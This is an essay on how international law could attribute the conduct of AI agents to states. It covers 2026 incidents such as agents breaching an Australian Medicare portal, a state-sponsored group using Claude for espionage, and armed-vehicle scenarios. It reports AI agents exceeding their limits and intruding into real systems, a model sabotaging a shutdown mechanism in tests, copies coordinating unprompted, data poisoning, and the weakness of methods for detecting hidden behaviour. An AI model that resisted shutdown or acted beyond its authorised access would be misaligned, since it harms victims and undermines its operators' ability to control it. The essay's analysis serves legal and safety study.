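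Australia might still have had an argument. An article on Just Security says that a state's duty of due diligence arguably covers AI agents that companies develop on its territory, including agents that malfunction. Such a claim usually depends on what the state knew or should have known. In June the US government could hardly have known about the Medicare breach, since OpenAI had not noticed it. After the Hugging Face disclosure on 21 July, Washington would find it harder to say that it had no reason to expect such incidents. The US government had also shown on 12 June, a week before the Medicare breach, that it could force a company to withdraw a model within hours.

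### How long it took to trace the acts

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the operator knew | When outsiders knew who it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| British evaluation | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August |
| Hugging Face | July | After more than a week, according to Reuters | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| German website | From May | Some weeks before September | Late August |

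The victim in the Medicare case waited longest to be told. OpenAI's security team found the breach in a review of billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI said that it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts".

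In the British and Australian cases, the victims did not work out who was behind the acts. Demir thought he was arguing with a person. Australia's agencies had missed the intrusion, and officials did not fully understand what the agent had done until after a technical meeting with OpenAI on 22 September, according to *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice for a week, until well after the threat was over, according to the headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026).

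Outsiders made the link themselves only in the German case. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested OpenAI, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site afterwards. The link was a good guess, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. Without that admission, the link could have been disputed, because anybody can name an account after OpenAI and many companies rent computers from Microsoft. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists evidence among the open legal questions these incidents raise, along with authority, attribution and accountability.

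Under the warship approach to the burden of proof, B must first trace the intrusion to the ministry's system. In 2026, tracing depended heavily on operators who searched their own records and admitted what their systems had done. An intelligence service running agents in secret would have much less reason to do either.

### How the operators and Australia responded

None of the operators argued that someone else was responsible for its agents. OpenAI told Australia that "our models took actions we did not intend", which denies intent but accepts that the models were its own. Operators stopped or reviewed the runs, told the victims, though not always promptly, and promised closer monitoring. The quality of these responses varied widely. The institute published its account a week after the alert, while OpenAI did not disclose the German incident before outsiders found it.

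Australia's government concentrated on the operator's failures. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its agencies and announced a new AI safety regulator, which could punish companies that do not report incidents quickly. One recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm that its company did not take reasonable steps to stop. By then, the federal police had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

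An offence of this kind would work against a company without anyone having to decide whether the model's conduct was the company's own. It would not work nearly as well against a state. If the British institute's agents had entered the Medicare portal, Australia could hardly have prosecuted the British government. It would have complained to London instead, and whether the agents' conduct was attributable to Britain would have mattered immediately.

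None of these incidents is a Stage 3 case, because no operator permanently lost control of a system. They show only that operators accepted the connection while they could still shut the system down. No court has ruled on whether any of the conduct was attributable to a state. The one state body involved had fairly little to lose by being open, since it had done no lasting damage, faced no claim, and publishes what AI models do as part of its job. A defence ministry whose system had shut down a foreign hospital would have far more to lose by admitting it.

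## What is being attributed: the model, the copy or the operation

In the British institute's tests, Mythos 5 acted against real targets in some runs and stayed inside the exercise in others. The "system" that acted against real targets could therefore be the model, the copy running at the time, or the whole evaluation. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a frigate, because its hull, crew and voyage are all in one place. With AI, two lawyers can agree on the facts and the rule and still attribute the act to different states, because they mean different things by "the system".

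### What "the system" can mean

A model's weights are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. Each running copy is an instance. An instance that works as an agent also has things the weights don't contain, such as standing orders, a memory of its earlier steps, and passwords. Many instances may share a job. Often a company runs them all as a service, so the customer sends requests and never holds the weights. The operation is the task someone uses the instances for, such as guarding a ministry's network or breaking into a foreign database.

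An online essay, *The Pando Problem*, compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of aspens that grow from one root system. Whether Pando is one tree or thousands depends on whether one counts genes or trunks. A stolen copy of an AI system is roughly like a cutting planted somewhere else, which has the same genes but not the same roots.

The views on whose act it was rest on different units, though their supporters seldom say which one they have chosen. The tool view concerns the operation, because it attributes the officials' decision to use the system for a particular purpose. The test of effective control does too, since the International Court of Justice asked who ran each specific operation. The organ view and the test of complete dependence need something that lasts from one operation to the next, as an army does, so the natural unit is a group of instances with a continuing job. A register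 needs separate entries, and its designers would have to decide whether to list models or deployments. People who go by origin are referring to the weights. Those who regard an uncontrolled system as a separate actor have the hardest unit to identify, because they need to know which copies are pursuing the same goals.

### Telling AI agents apart

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and gives tasks to a cluster of cheap open models. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The cheap models' instances no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy named in the logs.

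Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which connects what an AI did to the human behind it, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They think the law will need both, because owners often cannot foresee or watch what their agents do. By comparison, if a shop employee murders people, the law can punish the employee and not only the shop.

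Their example of thick identity is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both to deter them. The right boundary therefore depends on who shares goals, and with AI it may not match the boundary of a model or an instance.

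Some evidence suggests that the distinction between model and copy matters in practice. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That is a lot to infer from a change of prompt, since the new wording may simply have made shutdown sound more serious.

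Their solution, the A-corp, avoids the need to identify an AI's goals. Only acts that carry the corporation's digital certificate would count as its acts. The AIs running the corporation would share the certificate carefully, because an AI with other goals could waste the money and computing power they needed. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) mentions a similar proposal, a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

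A dispute between states usually requires solving only the thin problem. If forty instances in state A's ministry attack a hospital in state B, B needs to show that A was behind them, whether they were one agent or forty. Courts already hold companies responsible without knowing which employee did the damage. Thick identity becomes important when nobody is behind the system and B wants to deter or bargain with it. But the A-corp would be least useful then, because an escaped system running on hacked machines doesn't need a certificate.

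### An American model in a Chinese operation

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

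The group's framework, built around Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, divided each attack into small tasks for separate instances. People chose the targets, and the instances mapped the networks, found weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example this took one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

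Almost every layer of the system was American. Anthropic had trained the model, ran the service and could cut it off, and it banned the hackers' accounts as it found them. The hackers had only those accounts and their own framework. Yet Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese group, not to Claude or the United States. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the group had decided what the work was for.

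The campaign also shows why a single copy is a poor unit of attribution. The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and each task looked harmless by itself. A lawyer who examined one copy at a time would find a network scan or a password check, and would have to look at the whole operation to see the espionage.

All this connects the agents to the group, but the public evidence connecting the group to China is weaker. If the hackers were officers of a ministry, Article 4 would be enough, but if they were contractors, a victim would have to prove instructions, direction or control under Article 8. Anthropic's report does not reveal which they were, or its evidence that they were Chinese. Its finding traces the operation but does not settle whether it is legally attributable to China.

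### Maven and the war on Iran

In the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the layers were all American but had different owners. The US military's Maven Smart System puts data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map. The military owns the programme, the data company Palantir builds the software, and Anthropic supplied the language model, again Claude. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition models mark possible targets, and how a user can select one, compare the weapons available and order the strike from the same screen. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

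On the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Some early discussion was about what Claude had done, but Defense One (2026) considers this the wrong way to see it because Claude is one part of a larger system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report, attributed to US officials, that a then-unfinished investigation had found the United States responsible. *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* (Channel 4 News) mentions outdated targeting data as a possible cause, in which case the fault may not have been in a model.

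Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web (2026)). The company's ignorance would seriously weaken the case if attribution followed the model, but it hardly matters if attribution follows the strike, because the American armed forces, a state organ, carried it out. It also did not matter that Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon, having refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

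NATO allies use Maven too. If an ally's officer ordered a strike through it, the strike would be the ally's even though the software is American. That could change if the United States had also lent some of its own personnel.

### Whether one state can lend another an AI system

Under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct is an act of the borrowing state, provided that the organ is exercising that state's governmental authority. The commentary in the United Nations edition gives the example of a medical unit that works under another country's orders during an epidemic. Another example is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some independent Commonwealth countries. The court's decision on such an appeal is an act of the country the case came from, not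 of the United Kingdom.

To count as borrowed, an organ must act with the borrowing state's consent, for its purposes, and under its exclusive direction and control. Troops sent to help an ally do not qualify if they stay under their own state's authority. If an organ acts on the joint instructions of two states, its conduct is attributable to both.

If A lends its network-defence system to State D, Article 6 does not cover the system unless A's law has made it an organ or Pacholska's proposal becomes law, because the article applies only to something that is already an organ of the lender. It does not cover a private company's model for the same reason. Whether D has exclusive control would depend on the technical arrangement. D has it if A hands over the weights and D runs them on its own machines. If D has to send requests to A's data centre, A can read them and alter or stop the service,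 so D's control is hardly exclusive.

D would gain little by showing that Article 6 did not apply, because the officials who put the system to work are D's own organs. Article 6 matters more for people who come with the system. If A also sends six engineers from its ministry, and they work only under D's orders, their use of the system to defend D's government networks is D's act. Because Article 7 also covers borrowed organs, their use of the system is still D's act even if they break D's orders. If they continue to take instructions from A, it may be A's act or the act of both states.

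If A supplies the system knowing that D will use it to attack hospitals, A could be responsible under Article 16 for aiding another state's wrongful act, or under Article 17 if it directed and controlled D in committing that act. According to a United Nations compilation of rulings, the European Court of Human Rights named these as the alternatives to Article 6 in a 2018 ruling on Britain's use of foreign intelligence agencies. The commentary in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act* calls this "derived responsibility". A would be responsible for its own part in the attack, which would still be attributed to D.

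### Stolen, surviving and shared models

The model and the operation are completely separate in three harder cases. In the first, State E steals the weights of A's system and uses them against B. In the second, A deletes its system, but one copy keeps running elsewhere. In the third, two opposing governments use the same model.

| View | E steals the weights | One copy survives | Two governments use one model |
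|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | E's act | Disputed once A cannot stop the copy | Each government's own operation |
| State organ | E's act | Perhaps A's, unless A ended its official status | Each government's own deployment |
| Control | E's act | Not A's if A has lost control | Whichever government controls the copy |
| Registration | Depends on whether copies inherit A's entry | A's nationality, but not necessarily A's act | Clear only if the register lists deployments |
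| Origin | Points to A, wrongly | Points to A | Same answer for both sides |
| Separate actor | E's act, since E controls the copy | The copy's own, if nobody controls it | Each government's, unless it loses control |

The theft is legally the easiest case. A never consented, so Article 6 does not apply, and E's officials chose the target. If E stole only the weights, it did not take A's mandate, which was in the standing orders. In practice, though, theft may be the most dangerous case for A. Investigators who recovered the copy would find that it matched A's system and might blame A, which gives E a reason to steal a model even if it could build one. A could clear itself by proving the theft, but defence ministries are reluctant to admit a theft.

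The surviving copy is a harder case. If it runs on a forgotten machine that A can still reach, A has not lost control, and leaving the machine on is A's own omission. If A cannot reach it, the case is like Stage 3, except that A has tried to end the system's job and the copy may have no record of this. Similarly, Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, kept fighting the Second World War on a Philippine island until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty. On the organ view, A would probably have to announce that the mandate had ended, in addition to deleting the other copies.

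Deletion also destroys evidence. B could identify the survivor by comparing its weights with A's original, but not if A has deleted the original. A should therefore keep a sealed copy, and B should ask for one as soon as it suspects A. B needs to know who started the surviving copy, what job they gave it, and who can stop it now. It does not have to settle whether the survivor is "the same agent" as the deleted copies, a question Arbel and colleagues would find hard.

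Something close to the case of two governments has already happened. The Chinese group used Claude in 2025 and the American military used it in 2026. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* also mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. These were not all the same model, and the Chinese group got Claude's help by deception. Still, blaming "Claude" would not distinguish one side from the other.

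Unlike rifles, copies of a model might cooperate with each other. OpenAI's agents left each other advice on the German website, although nobody had told them to. If A's copy and B's copy did the same during a crisis, the agent in the "thick" sense might extend across both governments. The rule on joint instructions would not apply, because the two states had not instructed the copies together. Under the tool view, each government would still be responsible for its own deployment, but neither could be sure that its copy was working only for it.

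## What attribution is used for, and whether one test can serve every use

When two governments run copies of the same model, each may want to know whose act it is when a copy does something. Which facts matter, and how sure the government has to be, depend on whether it plans to claim compensation, strike back, let its courts hear a lawsuit, count the copy under an arms treaty, or stop buying the model. Mistakes differ in how much harm they do, since wrongly excluding a company from a tender loses it a contract, while retaliating against the wrong state may start a war.

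### Bans, arms limits and lawsuits

A system's country of origin works fairly well as the test for a procurement ban, because the buyer is worried about future risk and does not have to show that the maker's government has done anything wrong. A ministry that is too suspicious usually ends up paying more for a different product.

An arms agreement needs something inspectors can count. New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more, because inspectors could count parked bombers more easily than the bombs each might carry in a war. Nobody can count copies of a file, so a treaty on AI would probably have to count large computing sites.

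Possession is the natural test for counting AI systems under a treaty limit. If the test were control, a state could get under its limit by declaring some of its systems lost. Under New START, a launcher counted toward its owner's limit until the owner had converted or destroyed it by agreed procedures. An AI treaty could likewise count an escaped system toward its owner's total until other states were satisfied that the copies were gone.

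A state's immunity from foreign courts depends on the function it was performing. If the hospital in State B sued State A in B's courts, A would say that defending a ministry's networks is government work, which is usually enough for immunity. Article 12 of the United Nations convention on the immunity of states makes an exception for death, injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the author of the act was present in the country at the time. A's officials never left home, so the hospital would have to argue that the system itself was the author and was "present" on the hospital's server. It would also have to show that locked files are tangible property. A lawyer who had attributed the system's conduct to A by calling it a mere tool would therefore have to call it an author to get around A's immunity.

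### What A would spend on a precaution

Loss of control is a worse excuse in compensation than in any other use of attribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident with A's system would cost B 100, and that A always loses control of the system before the accident. The chance of an accident is 10 per cent if A does nothing, and 2 per cent if A spends 4 on a precaution, such as a stop mechanism that outsiders have tested.

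| Rule | Expected cost to A without the precaution | Expected cost to A with it | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always pays | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Takes the precaution |
| Loss of control excuses A | 0 | 4 | Does nothing |
| A pays only if it skipped the precaution | 10 | 4 | Takes the precaution |

The precaution costs 4 and prevents 8 in expected harm, so it is worth taking. If loss of control excuses A, A saves money by not taking it, and B bears the whole expected loss of 10.

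Making A always pay works only if B can find out who caused the accident. If B traces half of such accidents, A expects to pay 5 without the precaution and 4 + 1 = 5 with it, so A has no financial reason to take it. If B traces fewer than half, A saves money by skipping the precaution. In 2026, victims mostly relied on operators to tell them. India's computer emergency agency reported in October that AI developers' agents had read business records at Indian organisations, none of which had noticed, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*.

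Governments also respond to money less reliably than companies do. A defence minister may care more about the system's performance than about damages that the treasury might pay in ten years' time. The figures show which way a rule influences a state, but not how strongly.

### Due diligence

Due diligence works roughly like the rule that A pays only if it skipped the precaution. That rule gives A a good reason to be careful and leaves B with the remaining expected loss of 2. The difficulty is that B must prove A skipped the precaution. If B could do so in fewer than four accidents out of ten, A would expect to pay less than the 4 that the precaution costs, and would skip it.

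A court can ease this problem, as the International Court of Justice did in the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. The Court never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Since Albania alone controlled the area, the Court allowed Britain to rely on inferences from the surrounding facts. B could ask to do the same, because A alone holds the system's logs and test records.

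Rohit Gupta relies on the duty stated in that case, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Nehal Bhuta, commenting on Gupta's essay on Verfassungsblog, agrees that due diligence is relevant and points out that a 2016 chapter by Bhuta and Stavros Pantazopoulos already developed the comparison with cross-border harm. Gupta notes that the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which requires measures to protect human rights throughout a system's life, has exceptions for national defence and national security, which would cover A's ministry.

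A careful state also needs information. Cedric Pfeiler argues, in an essay summarised in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026), that a flag state cannot supervise an autonomous ship without its operating data, which may be on servers in another country whose law forbids sending the data abroad. Pfeiler concludes that flag states must make agreements with the countries where the servers are. A ministry that runs its system on rented foreign computers would need similar agreements before anything went wrong.

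Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* treats due diligence as the main route to holding a state responsible because, it says, the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That is too broad for agents that a ministry runs, since the injured state can also rely on the conduct of the ministry's officials.

### Liability without fault

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object pays for damage the object causes on the ground, without proof of fault. States could extend this rule to software. The rule has an exception for damage that results from the claimant's gross negligence or intentional acts.

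Canada's claim over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 is the usual precedent. The search for radioactive debris cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, and it claimed only the 6 million or so that it would not otherwise have spent. The satellite hit nobody, but Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. A hospital that had to replace its computers after an intrusion could make a similar argument. The case ended in a settlement, so it is only weak evidence that the convention covers such losses.

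Liability without fault also affects whether A deploys a system at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system is worth 5 to A. Under a due diligence standard, A spends 4 on the precaution and deploys it. B then bears an expected loss of 2, so the two states together lose 1. If A must compensate B regardless of fault, its expected cost is 6, so it does not deploy the system.

Another advantage is that payment does not imply wrongdoing. Launching a satellite is lawful, and Canada could not have taken countermeasures against the Soviet Union merely because one fell. No such treaty exists for software. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's related argument that current proposals on autonomous weapons do not close the enforcement gap when human control is absent.

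### Retaliation against a state that is itself a victim

Automatic attribution becomes dangerous if B uses it to justify retaliation. Suppose that one accident in ten led to a conflict costing the two states a total of 2,000. Even with the precaution, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of an accident, the expected cost of conflict would be 2 per cent × 10 per cent × 2,000 = 4. Adding this to the earlier total of 6 gives 10, the same as the expected cost of accidents if A had taken no precaution and nobody had retaliated. The result depends on the assumed chance of conflict, but the example shows that a rule that works well for compensation can do harm when used to justify retaliation.

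Present control matters much more here. Under Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility, B may take countermeasures only to induce A to comply with its obligations. If A cannot stop the system, freezing its assets will not change that, although it might make A pay or share information. If A turns out not to be responsible, the freeze is itself a wrongful act by B. Force against copies in a third state would depend on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which Terranova (2023) also describes as controversial in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*.

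Imagine that A has tested a fleet of armed underwater vehicles, which fire on anything they perceive as attacking A. Three accidents could follow:

- Flawed: the vehicles mistake two of B's warships, passing lawfully through A's coastal waters, for attackers and sink them.
- Poisoned: State E secretly corrupts the training data. The vehicles mistake B's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship, and fire on it and on a naval centre in B.
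- Competitive: A's vehicles meet B's just outside A's coastal waters and use sonar to examine them. B's vehicles jam the sonar. A's vehicles treat this as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's vehicles sink them.

The armed forces deployed the vehicles in each case, so attribution is fairly easy. It is harder to decide whether a state that uses force by mistake has broken the United Nations Charter, which does not specify how careful a state must be. Some lawyers think any mistaken use of force is unlawful. State practice gives some support to a more lenient rule. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible when it acts on a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree.

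Under the lenient rule, a state must act in good faith and as a reasonable state would. For the vehicles, this would mean good training data, realistic tests and a legal review of the weapon. It might also mean hiring friendly hackers to attack the system, testing it against another autonomous system, and requiring very high confidence before it fires. If reasonableness does not require these extra checks, states could adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does.

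In the flawed case, A might meet the lenient standard, though it should have to prove that. It would probably fail the stricter one, because thorough testing should have exposed the error. In the poisoned case, if E corrupted the data before A's final tests, A is probably responsible for missing it. If E broke in afterwards and A's security was reasonable, A has a plausible defence, and B's better complaint is against E. In the competitive case, both governments should have foreseen the encounter. In 2015 either might have pleaded that it was unforeseeable, but that plea is weak now that many states use such vehicles.

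Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state can breach the ban on force without being at fault. Most writers on the subject think that a state breaches the ban only if it intended to use force, and usually that it must have intended to use it against the state it hit. They point out that when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of outdated maps, China protested but did not invoke the ban by name. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said that it violated the UN Charter. This is suggestive, but Russia and Iraq did not name the ban either.

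Buchan would hold a state responsible for forcible effects that a reasonable state would have foreseen, even if it had done everything reasonable to prevent them. If a state planted a virus on an isolated foreign network and a technician accidentally carried it out, the state would be responsible for the damage elsewhere, because viruses are known to escape. It would not be responsible if freak weather brought down its drone. A state that deployed a system without being reasonably confident of its behaviour would be responsible for almost everything that followed. Marques similarly argues on the International Law Blog that data poisoning is too well known to excuse a state, unless the manipulation was highly sophisticated or unprecedented.

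This is a good test for compensation but a riskier one for the ban on force, because a government that believes it is the victim of unlawful force will be under pressure to respond with force. However, self-defence must be necessary, and B does not need to strike A after the poisoned accident if A contacts B at once and can show what E did.

The issue also arises outside AI. After a Russian drone hit a block of flats in Galati, in eastern Romania, *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) examined how international law regulates such unintended engagements.

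### Whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent

Most accidents with a network-defence system would fall well short of a use of force. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem considers a case close to the hospital intrusion. A state uses an AI model to defend itself and, unknown to the people who deployed it, the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem asks whether intent or some other mental element is part of the obligation to respect sovereignty.

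The analysis begins with two ways a state can breach that obligation. It can infringe another state's territorial integrity, for example by damaging equipment there, or it can interfere with or take over functions that belong to governments, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. Van Benthem assumes that sovereignty is a binding rule, which Britain denies. Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that a strict rule protects states from foreign intrusions but also restricts their own operations abroad.

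It seems a state can breach another state's sovereignty without intending to, because a breach depends on what happened in the other state. If state A meant only to map state B's network but its system permanently disabled the network, B suffers the same loss as if A had planned it. As a matter of policy, too, the less control A keeps over an operation, the stronger the case for making A bear the risk of mistakes, since B had no say in the decision to run it.

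The rule against intervention is different because it prohibits coercion, which is hard to do by accident. If A's system disabled election computers in B, A could breach B's sovereignty without having intended anything, but it would have intervened in B's affairs only if it meant to deprive B of a choice. Lawyers have not settled whether an excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes, like the one in the law of war, limits responsibility for breaches of sovereignty, and states that expect to be victims have little reason to accept one.

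### Telling a lost system from a disowned one

If loss of control protects A from retaliation, A has a reason to claim it falsely. The definition of a "control incident" that American agencies adopted in October 2026 illustrates the problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* defines the term as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the agent's limits without direction from an operator or an adversary. The definition is useful to a company investigating its own agents. A rival government cannot apply it, because the evidence that nobody ordered the action is in the owner's files.

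B can learn more from what A does next. If A has lost control of the system, it wants the copies gone, but if it is secretly using the system, it wants them to survive. B should therefore ask for help that would ruin any secret operation. A could cancel the system's credentials, identify the software flaws the system exploits, tell the owners of infected machines how to find it, and agree not to object when other states delete copies. Assurances alone are weak evidence, as Japan's promises over Manchuria showed.

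An honest government may still refuse to share this information, because it would show a rival how to defeat its other systems. A neutral laboratory could test A's claim without passing the weights to B. A could also deposit its standing orders and the results of its stop tests with an outsider before anything went wrong, so that nobody could suspect it of inventing them afterwards. But A could still have trained the system to ignore the orders. To check this, an inspector would also need the training records, and current methods for detecting hidden behaviour in a model are imperfect.

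The other difficulty is time. Australia waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach, but a military crisis may last only hours. A direct line between governments would help. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed to set up a communication channel on AI. A warning through such a channel would be much more convincing if it arrived before B noticed the attack.

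### Whether several tests would invite abuse

International law applies different tests to the same object, as the mutinied frigate shows. But a dishonest government could exploit this flexibility. A could call the AI system its property when B captures a copy, an instrument of the state when the hospital sues, and a runaway when B demands compensation. Estoppel, which can hold a state to its earlier statements, would not reliably prevent this, because it generally requires the other state to have relied on the statement to its disadvantage.

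B could also be selective, accepting that A had lost control when B wanted A's help and denying it when B wanted an excuse to attack A.

A treaty could limit this by attaching fixed consequences to a public declaration that a system is lost. After declaring, A would be safe from retaliation for the system's later acts, but it would have to pay for the damage, help other states find the copies, and let them delete any they found. The system would still count toward A's total under any arms limit until the copies were gone. If the declaration were false, A would then lose the operation it was trying to hide.

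An honest A might still prefer silence. In the invented example, A owes 100 if it declares, but expects to owe only 50 if it keeps quiet and B has an even chance of tracing the accident. Doubling the bill for states that concealed a loss would only make the two choices equal. To make declaring the better choice, the penalty would have to be higher still, or the bill for early disclosure lower.

Several tests look workable on these terms between governments that admit to running such systems and expect to deal with each other again. The tests are much easier to abuse if an intelligence service has never acknowledged its system, because the service can let the system go without declaring anything. B would then have to rely on tracing and on what it could infer from the system's targets.
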